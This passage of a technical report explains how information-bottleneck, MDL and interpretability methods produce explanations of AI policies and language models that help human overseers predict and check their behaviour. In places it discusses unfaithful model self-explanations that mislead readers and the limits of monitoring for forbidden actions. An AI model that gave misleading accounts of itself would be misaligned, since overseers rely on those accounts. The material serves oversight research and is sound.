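In MDL, the code used to write explanations down can change which explanation is selected, but the information bottleneck needs no such code. It sorts the policy's states into groups and measures how much information each group gives about the state and about the action. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced it in *The information bottleneck method* for problems such as compressing recorded speech while keeping the words. They point out that rate-distortion theory needs a distortion function first, and that choosing one already decides which features matter. The bottleneck instead requires choosing a second variable that the compressed version should help predict, which for a policy is the action.

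### The objective and the algorithm

Let *S* be the state, *A* the policy's action and *Z* the group that contains the state. The mutual information between two variables is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))].

If a policy tosses a coin at every step, *I*(*S*; *A*) is zero. If the state fully determines which way it pushes, and half of its pushes are to the left, *I*(*S*; *A*) is 1 bit.

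The bottleneck looks for the grouping that minimises

*I*(*S*; *Z*) − β × *I*(*Z*; *A*).

The first term is the detail about the state that the group keeps, in bits per decision. The second is what the group reveals about the action. The weight β sets how many bits of detail are worth keeping to gain one bit about the action. At β = 0 all states fall into one group, and a larger β allows finer groups. (Some papers put β on the first term, which reverses its effect.)

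Tishby and colleagues prove that the best grouping satisfies three equations:

1. *q*(*z*|*s*) is proportional to *q*(*z*) × 2^(−β*D*(*s*, *z*)).
2. *q*(*z*) = Σ *p*(*s*) *q*(*z*|*s*), summed over states.
3. *q*(*a*|*z*) = Σ *p*(*a*|*s*) *p*(*s*) *q*(*z*|*s*) / *q*(*z*), summed over states.

Here *q*(*z*|*s*) is the share of state *s* that belongs to group *z*, and *D*(*s*, *z*) is the divergence, in bits, between the policy's action probabilities in *s* and the average probabilities in *z*. This measure of error follows from the objective, so it doesn't need to be chosen separately. The algorithm starts from a guess and applies the three equations in turn until nothing changes. This is the Blahut–Arimoto method with an extra step that updates each group's action probabilities. It can stop at a grouping that isn't the best one but that small changes don't improve, so it's worth running from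 several starting guesses.

A state can belong 98% to one of these soft groups and 2% to another, which is awkward in an explanation. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (Strouse and Schwab, 2016) replaces *I*(*S*; *Z*) with the entropy *H*(*Z*), the average number of bits needed to name the group. Each state then goes entirely to the group with the highest log₂ *q*(*z*) − β*D*(*s*, *z*). The first term gives larger groups a higher score. A group that becomes empty never fills again, so Strouse and Schwab start with as many groups as states. They warn that running the soft version to the end and then rounding usually gives a worse result.

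### Eight states and one weight

Suppose a warehouse vehicle's chance of braking depends on whether a person is near, whether the aisle is narrow and whether the load is heavy. The eight combinations are equally common:

| Situation | States | Chance of braking |
|---|---|---|
| Person near and aisle narrow, any load | 2 | 95% |
| Only one of those two, heavy load | 2 | 85% |
| Only one of those two, light load | 2 | 35% |
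| Neither, any load | 2 | 5% |

The full state reveals 0.464 bits about the action. With hard groups, the best groupings are:

| β | Groups, by chance of braking | *H*(*Z*) | *I*(*Z*; *A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | All states together | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2.5 to 9 | 95% with 85%; 35% with 5% | 1 bit | 0.397 bits |
| 9 to 48 | 95% with 85%; 35%; 5% | 1.5 bits | 0.453 bits |
| Above 48 | All four separate | 2 bits | 0.464 bits |

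Going from two groups to three adds 0.5 bits of detail and 0.056 bits of information about the action, so three groups are better than two only when β is above about 9. Two states with the same chance of braking always stay in the same group, because telling them apart gives no more information about the action.

The soft version gives similar groups, but a state can belong partly to more than one. At β = 5, a state with a 35% chance of braking diverges by 0.09 bits from a group that averages a 20% chance and by 1.28 bits from one that averages 90%. If the groups are equally large, the first equation assigns about 98% of the state to the 20% group.

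An overseer may need to know that the vehicle brakes 35% of the time when a person is near in a wide aisle and the load is light, but 5% of the time when the aisle is wide and clear. The 20% average hides this difference. Setting β above 9 separates the two cases, but the method gives no reason to choose a β of 10 over a β of 5.

Some useful groupings are out of reach at every β. One says that the vehicle brakes 5% of the time if the aisle is wide and clear, and 72% of the time otherwise. This keeps 0.276 bits about the action for 0.811 bits of detail, and nothing with as little detail does better. But it lies in a dent in the curve, so no β selects it. Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022), in *Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck*, found that almost all of the best groupings in their tests lay in such dents. Their algorithm finds them as follows:

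1. Start with every state in its own group.
2. Try merging each pair of groups.
3. Keep every grouping that no other beats on both detail and information.
4. Continue merging from these and from some near misses, which are less likely to be followed up the further they fall short.

Tan and colleagues suggest choosing a grouping at a corner of the resulting curve, well ahead of its neighbours, because noise in the data is less likely to change it. In the vehicle example, the corner is the two-group solution. The first bit of detail adds 0.397 bits of information about the action, and the next half bit adds only 0.056. Using a corner sets the size without anyone choosing β, but the two-group solution still hides the 35% case.

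If a reader can manage only a limited number of groups, one can cap the number directly. *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information* (2016) proves that, for a fixed number of groups, some hard grouping keeps as much information as any soft one.

### Copying an expert with fewer states

*State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning* (Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to policies to find how few groups of states an agent needs to act about as well as an expert it observes. The main test was an 11 × 11 grid divided into four rooms, where the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward for reaching the opposite one. The expert followed the best policy but took a random action 5% of the time. Without this noise, the divergence between a state and a group would be infinite whenever the expert's action in that state never occurred in the group.

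The best policies found with a single group lost about 0.45 in value, while those with two groups came close to the expert. The algorithm found four groups at β = 1, five at β = 2 and nine at β = 20, and solved the task each time. The four groups roughly matched the four directions of movement. These results concern value, so they don't show how often a reader of the two-group version would predict the expert's next move.

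*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) compresses actions as well as states. The same behaviour can need different commands in different situations. For a walking robot, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted, and the left leg when the right is planted. An explanation that groups these commands can use one rule for both legs.

Rosas sets separate prices on information about states and about actions. The method needs no expert, because it counts two state-action pairs as similar if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar next states. Rosas started with coarse groups and raised β whenever the agent had learned about as much as the current groups allowed. The table shows the share of effective states and actions (2 to the power of the information kept, divided by the original number) when the agent first performed optimally:

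| Task | States kept | Actions kept | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 37% | 86% | 32% |
| Taxi | 67% | 24% | 16% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 37% | 36% | 13% |

In the taxi task, picking up and dropping off passengers matter only in a few places, so most of the savings come from actions. An engineer could use this split to decide whether to simplify an explanation's conditions or its list of actions. But like the optimal trees discussed earlier, these groups describe what the task requires, and an existing policy may do something else.

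Sanneman and colleagues used the hard version to make the coloured maps in their study of workload, with a square's reward as the target instead of an action. To make the deliberately poor maps, they reran the method with an irrelevant target, such as the square's horizontal position. In the colour task, some groups predicted redness when the reward depended on blueness. Three targets at five levels of complexity gave 15 explanations in each domain, including pairs that were equally complex but differed in accuracy. The same procedure would work for policies, with the action as the true target.

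### Why the method fails for deterministic policies

Many deployed policies always take the same action in a given state, so *A* is a function of *S*. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that β no longer controls the size of the result in this case.

A group can't contain more information about the action than about the state, so *I*(*Z*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *Z*). It also can't contain more than *H*(*A*), the total uncertainty about the action. For a deterministic policy, a trivial scheme reaches these limits by reporting the policy's action with probability α and a blank otherwise. The report contains α × *H*(*A*) bits about the state, all of which are also about the action. The best curve is therefore a straight line up to *H*(*A*) and flat after that.

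On the straight part, the objective equals (1 − β) × *I*(*S*; *Z*). If β is below 1, the minimum is at zero bits, with all states in one group. If β is above 1, the minimum is at *H*(*A*), with one group for each action. If β is exactly 1, the objective is the same at every point on the straight part. Neither grouping is useful as an explanation, because a single group doesn't show when the vehicle brakes, and one group per action identifies the braking states only by the fact that the vehicle brakes in them.

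Almost deterministic policies have almost the same problem. If the four chances of braking in the vehicle example were 99.9%, 99%, 1% and 0.1%, the two-group solution would be best for every β between 1.05 and about 320.

For any β up to 1, a single group minimises the objective in both the soft and hard versions. In Abel and colleagues' results, the soft version did no better than a single group until β reached 1, so it was giving the right answer. The hard version improved well before that because its search got stuck before reaching the minimum, which left it with extra groups that were useful. Abel and colleagues suspect instead that the soft version had a harder search.

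Kolchinsky and colleagues confirmed the problem on images of handwritten digits. Varying β gave only three kinds of result: no compression, one cluster per digit, and a single cluster for everything. They propose squaring the first term, which amounts to minimising

*I*(*S*; *Z*)² − β × *I*(*Z*; *A*).

On the straight part of the curve, the minimum is now at β/2 bits, so raising β from 1 to 2 moves it from half a bit to one bit. With this change, the solutions had 10, 6, 3 or 1 clusters of digits. But the groupings varied between runs. One three-cluster solution put the digits 1 and 7 in separate clusters and the other eight digits together. The digits are about equally common, so all groupings with the same cluster sizes get about the same score.

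The squared objective therefore determines the explanation's size but not its content. Suppose a deterministic vehicle drives on, slows down, brakes and reverses equally often. Merging any two of these actions leaves 1.5 of the 2 bits of information. The bottleneck therefore gives merging "slow down" with "brake" the same score as merging "drive on" with "brake", although confusing the second pair would be far more dangerous.

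A distortion based on value can distinguish them. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) assigns each group the action with the highest average value across its members, and calls a grouping exactly action-sufficient if this is always the action one would choose with full information. For other groupings, one can measure the value lost. To explain an existing policy, one should use the policy's own values and penalize the absolute difference, for the reasons given in the discussion of error measures. Sanneman and colleagues likewise used squared error in the reward, because mutual information does not treat some wrong predictions as worse than others.

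The third remedy is to use a stochastic policy. Many networks output a probability for each action. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that the curve bends everywhere if every action has a nonzero probability in every state. Adding the same small amount of noise everywhere, as Abel and colleagues did, hardly helps because the policy remains nearly deterministic. The probabilities must differ meaningfully. If the deployed system always takes its most likely action, the probabilities describe the network's preferences rather than what an overseer will see it do.

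The information-limited policies described earlier are designed to act partly at random. Abel and colleagues trace them to work by Rubin, Shamir and Tishby in 2012, which penalized *I*(*S*; *A*). Such a policy uses less information by acting more randomly where the choice matters little, so its action probabilities show which decisions matter more. But this works only if the policy was trained with the penalty. Applying the penalty to an existing policy would produce a different policy, and explaining that one would not explain the original.

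### Groups that nobody can describe

*I*(*S*; *Z*) measures how much a group reveals about the state, which has little to do with how long a description is needed to specify the states in the group. The coin-flip policy is the extreme case, since it carries 1 bit per decision but takes 1,024 bits to write down.

The vehicle's two groups are easier to describe, because it usually brakes when at least two of the three facts hold. A decision tree for this rule takes five questions and six leaves, while one that separates the wide, clear aisle from everything else takes two questions and three leaves. The first tree is twice the size of the second, although the two groupings differ by less than 0.2 bits per decision.

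In larger problems, there may be no list of members. Abel and colleagues also used a neural network to compress the screens of the Atari game Breakout into 25 numbers. To see what the numbers contained, they had to reconstruct the screens. The paddle and the bricks were visible in the reconstructions at a high β, but much of this detail was gone at a low β.

After finding the groups, the engineer has to put them into a readable form, for instance by fitting a tree that predicts a state's group from its features. The engineer should then compare the tree with the policy, because the groups' score doesn't apply to the tree. Alternatively, the engineer can consider only groups that a readable explanation can express. In the vehicle example, asking only whether a person is near also produces two equal groups, but it keeps 0.153 bits about the action instead of 0.397. Limiting the reader to that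 one question therefore loses 0.244 bits. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* goes further and describes states by named concepts before choosing actions, so every group has a description from the start.

Rosas tried to describe the groups after they had been formed, in a task where an agent restarts failed computers arranged in a ring. Rosas measured how much information the groups carried about various readable features, and found 1.20 bits about the pattern of failures among three neighbouring machines and 0.97 bits about the number of failed machines. Every reported feature scored below 0.5 on a normalised scale. The features suggest what the groups are about, but none of them could replace the groups in an explanation.

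### Compared with minimum description length

The two methods have the same form. If *L* is the written length of a tree and *n* is the number of decisions, the MDL total is *L* plus *n* times the uncertainty about the action that remains once the leaf is known. Minimising this is the same as minimising

*L* − *n* × *I*(*Z*; *A*),

where *Z* is the leaf. The written length takes the place of *I*(*S*; *Z*), and *n* takes the place of β. Unlike the number of queries, β does not grow when the engineer collects more data. But *n* can be set to the number of decisions a supervisor has to predict, and nothing in the supervisor's work corresponds to β.

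Rare situations show the difference between bits per decision and bits written once. Suppose a policy brakes 95% of the time in one kind of state and 5% of the time in all others. The table shows when each method gives the rare kind its own group, if a leaf takes 10 bits to write:

| Frequency of the rare state | Bottleneck | MDL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | β above 2.2 | More than 270 decisions |
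| 1 in 1,000 | β above 3.0 | More than 2,600 decisions |

When the state becomes ten times rarer, MDL needs about ten times as many decisions to justify the leaf, while the required β rises by only about a third, because a rare group adds very little to the average bits per decision. The bottleneck is therefore better than MDL at preserving a rare critical state, provided the policy behaves differently there. However, it is a poor guide to the explanation's length, because the reader has to learn about the extra group however rarely it comes up.

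The bottleneck is therefore most useful before fitting a tree, to find how many distinct kinds of behaviour a stochastic policy has and which rare states stand out. An error limit or MDL should then determine the length of the readable version.

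## The same choice for language models and network internals

A large language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). When the model works as an agent, some of its tokens form tool calls, such as a command to send an email. An overseer may prefer to treat each whole reply or tool call as one action.

A decision tree over the raw text would be too large to be practical. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, study a small language model with a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and a maximum input length of 512 tokens. That allows about 10 to the power 2,407 full-length inputs, compared with 1,048,576 states in the cart-pole grid. If each question in the tree is about the token at one position, checking whether the word "not" occurs anywhere can take 512 questions. Adding one word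 at the start also moves every later word to a new position. Questions about meaning, such as whether the user wants medical advice, would make the tree much smaller, but answering them would probably require another language model.

So people instead describe a language model's behaviour in words or explain the computation inside it. Suzuki and Wang's limit on completely faithful explanations applies to both, because their proof doesn't restrict the form of the explanation.

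### Scoring a description by the predictions it allows

A tree gives an action for every state, but a description in words needs a reader to turn it into predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two tests. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees one input with its output and explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. The second test usually works like this:

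1. Ask the model a question and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Change the question and record the new answer.
3. Have a reader, either a person or another language model, predict the new answer without seeing the explanation.
4. Have the reader predict it again with the explanation, and compare the accuracy.

The third step prevents the explanation from getting credit for what the reader could have guessed without it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which uses both human and model readers, points out that accuracy can also fall when an explanation misleads the reader.

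Results so far conflict on whether a model's explanations of itself help a reader predict its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they helped a second model do so, for every model tested. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped with predicting news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of the five models that read them. After training, the explanations helped the weak readers but hurt the strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The error of a description therefore depends on the reader.

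### Whether longer descriptions help

Few studies vary the length of explanations. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests the three factors a model cites as most important and states that its evaluation does not determine the best length.

The nearest thing to a fidelity curve comes from descriptions of features, which are patterns in a network's internal activity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) had a model describe 2,240 features under three word limits, and scored the descriptions with a ranking test in which only a perfect order counted:

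| Word limit in the instruction | Average length | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 words | 57.3% |
| 30 | 29.3 words | 58.9% |
| 60 | 35.5 words | 60.2% |

Quadrupling the limit added only about 12 words and 2.9 percentage points. The descriptions overran the shortest limit and fell well short of the longest, so a curve should use their actual length, not the limit. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a ten-word cap lowered one prediction-based score for features of Apertus-8B but had little effect for the much smaller Pythia-160M. The description length worth reading may therefore depend on the network.

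Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, asked models for concise or comprehensive explanations. They inserted a word into a problem, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the word. In one problem, a man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the model has to judge whether the man is outdoors. At first, the model gave a 99.8% probability that the text doesn't settle the question. When they described the building as "greyish", the model gave a 93.8% probability that the man was outdoors, but its explanation didn't mention the word.

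An earlier version of this test only penalised explanations for omitting influential words, so repeating the entire problem earned a perfect score. Siegel and colleagues also count mentions of words that had no influence. Suppose a model's concise explanations mention 40% of the influential words and 10% of the others, while its comprehensive ones mention 80% and 50%. These two points define a curve, and the area under it, called F-AUROC, is 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. F-AUROC is a single score for the model across levels of detail, and doesn't show which level to use.

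The correlation between influence and mention does differ between concise and comprehensive explanations, but which kind scores higher depends on the share of inserted words that are influential. Concise explanations score higher if 10% are influential (0.27 versus 0.18), and comprehensive ones score higher if 90% are (0.21 versus 0.19).

A limit on length can also apply to a list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for at most *n* principles that best enable a language model to reconstruct a set of choices between pairs of answers, which is like finding the best tree with at most *n* leaves. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), such lists reproduced 64.5% of the choices and an improved method reproduced 65.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The results also depended on which model applied the principles.

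Descriptions can cover a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation, the list of numbers a layer produces at one token. A second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description. For three Claude models, the rebuilt numbers captured about 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this score measures how closely the two lists of numbers match and does not measure whether the description is true.

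The score can also reward copying. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that receives activations from 12 positions. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The last 12 tokens alone recovered 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the descriptions. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, these descriptions have a limit of 150 tokens, so their scores cover only one length limit and do not show what a shorter description would lose.

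### Proofs of different lengths

An account of a network's internal computation can support a guarantee, which sampled predictions cannot. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies 151 small networks trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks are one-layer transformers, a very simple form of the design behind language models. They give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

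Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation on the network's weights, and establishes that the network's accuracy is at least some value. Its length is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16,777,216 inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
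| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use worst-case limits for parts of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because the structure of these networks guarantees that they are right on an input if they are right on certain simpler inputs related to it. This proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is another 16 times shorter but loses 25 more points.

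The last two proofs are about equally long but treat sums differently. Suppose one part of the network contributes *y* and another contributes −*y*, give or take 1, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The sum is never below −1. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 − 11 = −11, because it uses *y* = 0 for the first part and *y* = 10 for the second. Moving the second part's average, −*y*, into the first part before taking the worst cases gives −1.

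A more faithful explanation also gives a tighter guarantee at the same length. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number receiving it. This is nearly true of all the networks, and the guarantees were tighter for those that fit the assumption better, although in the clearest case the fit explained only 41% of the variation in tightness.

The main obstacle is that small errors could add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

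These proofs bound how well the network does its task, not how often a reader would predict its output. Their length also measures how much work a computer does. A person wouldn't read through two million multiplications but could easily read the account of attention and copying, which takes two sentences.

### Rewriting activations in fewer bits

Gross and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Researchers studying such models often begin with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as "legal text".

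Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use MDL to choose the size of the dictionary and the number of active features. They compare SAEs with the same reconstruction error and choose the one with the shortest code. If *L* features out of *D* are active and each feature's strength takes *B* bits, the code takes at most about

*L* × (*B* + log₂ *D*) bits per token.

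The logarithm is the cost of saying which feature is active. For one layer of the language model GPT-2, with *B* = 7, the formula gives:

| Description | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The original 768 numbers | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| One feature for each possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257 to the power 128 | 2,006 |

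The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row because it multiplies the 7 bits for strength by the 1,999 bits for naming the feature instead of adding them. With addition, the SAE still has the shortest code, but by a factor of 1.4 rather than ten. It is also the only one of the three that loses information, capturing 93% of the variance.

These figures exclude the dictionary, which a sender transmits only once. A human reader has to learn what the features mean, and this may be most of the work. The earlier distinction between bits per decision and bits written once applies here too, on a much larger scale.

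On images of handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest code learned features that looked like pen strokes. SAEs with more active features learned dots and fragments, while those with fewer learned nearly whole digits.

Minimising bits can also discourage unnecessary features. Suppose facts A and B each hold for 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one feature for each, or three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average. But if A and B are independent, it takes 0.954 bits per input, compared with 0.938 for the two-feature version. If A and B occur together in 5% of inputs, the three-feature version takes only 0.859 bits, so adding the third feature reduces the total.

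### The price of features with one meaning

A short code may combine unrelated ideas in one feature. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) studies how much preventing this worsens rate and distortion. "Rate" here means the average number of active features, not a number of bits.

Suppose many texts in the training data are both German and about invoices. A combined feature counts as one active feature on these texts, while separate "German" and "invoice" features count as two. If the SAE can use only a few features, combining the two reduces its error. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' encoding for GPT-2, each additional active feature adds about 22 bits per token, so keeping the meanings separate lengthens the description.

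Mencattini and colleagues prove that, at a fixed error, requiring purer features can never reduce the lowest possible rate, because fewer SAEs meet the stricter requirement. They also prove that the rate rises whenever the best SAE mixes concepts, assuming that concepts are perpendicular directions, that each is either present or absent, and that every feature is a plain sum of concepts. Under these assumptions, the rate and the error of a single-meaning SAE add up to the average number of concepts present. If that number is 3 and the SAE uses two features on average, its error is 1. This rule may not hold for real activations.

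They also use the trade-off to test measures of interpretability. When one SAE has both fewer active features and a lower error than another, they expect its features to be more mixed. But in one set of SAEs, AutoInterp, a score based on a language model's judgement, rated the first SAE as more interpretable in 89% of such pairs. Some of these cases may reflect poor training rather than a faulty score, because a poorly trained SAE can be worse in all three respects.

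### What kind of description should be short

Gauderis and colleagues designed their framework for explanations of internal computation. It minimises complexity subject to a limit on faithfulness, and requires the description of each part to be detailed enough to rebuild that part within a set tolerance. If every description is exact, the whole explanation is exact too, but errors within the tolerance can build up across parts, as Gross and colleagues found, so the whole explanation needs its own test.

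Gauderis and colleagues divide complexity into the bits needed to describe the parts and their connections, and the effort of relating the parts to ideas the reader already has. A rewrite that saves 500 bits of description but adds 800 bits of effort makes the explanation worse. The description length can be calculated, but the effort depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues prove that shortening the description always helps if the encoding gives shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. However, finding such an encoding requires knowing what people find easy to interpret, which is the original problem.

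Bushnaq and colleagues break up a network's parameters, the learned numbers themselves, instead of its activations. They divided a four-layer language model into about 10,000 simple parts that add up to almost the whole network, and trained another network to predict which parts matter for each token. An average of 205 did. The table shows how well the model predicts text when it uses only some of its parts. The last column is the share of the original training after which the model performed equally well:

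| Parts in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Parts with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The small increases in loss hide a large drop in ability, so the choice of error measure matters here too.

Counting the parts in use is not enough, because one could invent a part for each training text that does nothing but reproduce the model's output on it. Each explanation would then have one part, but together the parts would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. To exclude this, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts is removed. Their model meets this requirement only partly. Removing harmful combinations found by a short search changed its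 outputs moderately, and removing those found by a search 16 times longer changed them drastically.

Bushnaq and colleagues then ask which description should be short. SAEs shorten the description of the activations, and their own method shortens the description of the parameters in use. People want a short description of the computation, meaning how each step turns its inputs into outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues treat their measure as a stand-in for the length of that description, and say that no principled general measure exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, similarly note that explanations can rank differently by number of parts, length in bits and length of the shortest program.

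### What carries over from decision trees

An engineer can still measure an explanation's error at several lengths and plot error against length, whether length is counted in words, active features or operations. The engineer still has to choose an error measure and separately score critical states, such as requests that could lead an agent to delete files.

**English has no agreed code for measuring an explanation's length.** For a decision tree, the number of bits follows from its inputs and thresholds. The instruction "be tactful" is short only because the reader already knows a great deal about tact, so its length would change with a different reader or a different model used to compress the text.

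**No test set can cover every prompt.** A computer can check every state in the cart-pole grid, but a language model has too many possible prompts to check them all. A description that correctly predicts the model's behavior on 1,000 random prompts could still have an error rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 wrong predictions in a million requests. The test also gives little evidence about kinds of prompts that the sample left out.

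**It is unclear how much longer explanations burden readers.** In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people learned a problem-solving strategy with the help of explanations. Brief explanations by experts helped those who started out stronger, while longer ones by a language model helped no more than learning alone, even though language models had rated them highly. The comparison was exploratory, and the explanations differed in more than length. Still, the result is a reason to test explanations on their intended human readers, using the same kind of test as for trees, even if a model has already scored explanations of every length.

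## Setting the error limit from the oversight task

Anyone who limits an explanation's error in critical states to 2% has to justify choosing 2% rather than 10%. The right limit depends on what the reader will do with the explanation.

Suppose a supervisor watches the warehouse vehicle and can stop it remotely whenever a person is in its path. The company assigns a loss of 10 to a needless stop and a loss of 500 to failing to stop a vehicle that drives on. If the tree predicts that the vehicle will brake and the supervisor does nothing, the average loss is 500 times the chance that the prediction is wrong. Doing nothing is therefore better than stopping only if that chance is below 10/500, or 2%. If the loss from a needless stop were 50, the limit would be 10%.

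### Four tasks for the same vehicle

Rao proposes a separate requirement for each purpose an explanation serves. Each one would specify the relevant inputs, the largest tolerable error, the permitted kind of explanation and its greatest complexity. For the vehicle, four such requirements might look like this:

| Task | Relevant states | Error measure | Tolerable error | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
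| Predicting the next action under time pressure | Those where the supervisor can still step in | Share of "brake" predictions that are wrong | 2%, with the costs above | Seconds, after training |
| Approving the system | Ordinary and critical states, scored separately | Disagreement in each group | The failure rate allowed, minus the tree's own | Hours or days |
| Investigating an incident | The recorded states before it, and small changes to them | Any mismatch with the recorded actions | None | Days or weeks |
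| Checking that a forbidden action never occurs | Every state that can arise | States where the policy takes the action and the explanation does not predict it | None | No limit if a computer does the checking |

A balanced tree with 64 leaves has six questions on each path, and answering them takes a minute at ten seconds each. So a supervisor who must predict the network's next action and has only five seconds to act needs to learn the tree beforehand. A screen could show the tree's prediction at once, but it could just as easily show the network's own next action, which would be exact.

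Suppose the approver will approve the policy only if it fails to brake in at most 2% of critical states, and the tree fails to brake in 0.5% of them. The policy can fail where the tree brakes only if the two disagree, so the policy's failure rate is at most 0.5% plus the rate of disagreement. The two can therefore disagree in at most 1.5% of critical states. The engineer's 64-leaf tree meets this limit, with 1% disagreement, but the 16-leaf tree does not, with 8%. Reading every question once takes about 11 minutes for the 64-leaf tree and 43 minutes for the 256-leaf tree, so an approver has time to read either, although understanding them takes longer.

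An approver who can list the critical states could also run the policy in them and measure its failure rate directly. The tree is more useful for finding dangerous conditions that nobody has listed.

**Investigation.** Suppose the log contains 20 decisions from the moments before a collision. If errors were independent, a tree with 95% fidelity would have a 36% chance of matching all 20, and a tree with 99% fidelity would have an 82% chance. The investigator can check the tree against the log and, if it doesn't match, fit a new one to states near the incident. The new tree also has to match the policy when one input changes, such as the weight of the load, because the investigator wants to know what would have prevented the collision.

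**Forbidden actions.** Average fidelity does not help here, since a tree that matches the policy in 99.9999% of states may miss the only state where the policy takes the forbidden action. Predicting the forbidden action where the policy does not take it causes only false alarms. A very short explanation can therefore be enough, such as "the vehicle exceeds walking speed only outside the marked crossings". This is a poor guide to when the vehicle goes fast, but if it is true, the vehicle never exceeds walking speed on a marked crossing. Somebody has to prove it for the policy itself, because a proof about a surrogate does not cover the states where the two differ. The alternative is a separate device that blocks the action whatever the policy chooses.

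### The value of an explanation to its reader

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a general way to value an explanation by the decision it informs. It treats the explanation as information and uses a standard measure from decision theory, the value of information. This is the best average score anyone could reach with the information, minus the best average score without it.

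Suppose the supervisor's vehicle fails to brake in 50 of every 1,000 encounters with a person. Without a prediction, the supervisor should always stop the vehicle, because the average loss per encounter is 10 for always stopping and 25 for doing nothing. A supervisor who knew in advance which 50 encounters were dangerous would stop the vehicle only in those, for an average loss of 0.5 per encounter. That knowledge is therefore worth 9.5 per encounter.

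A tree supplies part of that knowledge. If half of its errors in these encounters are missed failures and half are false alarms, the results are:

| Leaves | Missed failures | False alarms | Average cost of following the tree | Value of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | 40 | 20.5 | 0 |
| 64 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 256 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 8.25 |

The 16-leaf tree is right in 92% of these encounters, but it is no use to a supervisor. About 4% of its "brake" predictions are wrong, which is above the 2% limit, so a sensible supervisor would ignore the tree and stop the vehicle every time.

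### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

According to Proposition 1 of Guo and colleagues, an explanation can't raise the best possible score for a reader who already has the model's inputs and output, knows how these relate to the outcome, and always picks the best action. A fixed procedure produces the explanation from the inputs and output, so this reader could work it out and follow any decision rule that uses it. By a similar argument, a reader who has all the inputs doesn't need the model's output either.

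In the vehicle example, someone who could work through the network in their head would know which 50 encounters were dangerous without seeing a tree. The tree is worth 7 to the supervisor only because the supervisor can't do this. Its value therefore depends on the reader's limits as well as its accuracy.

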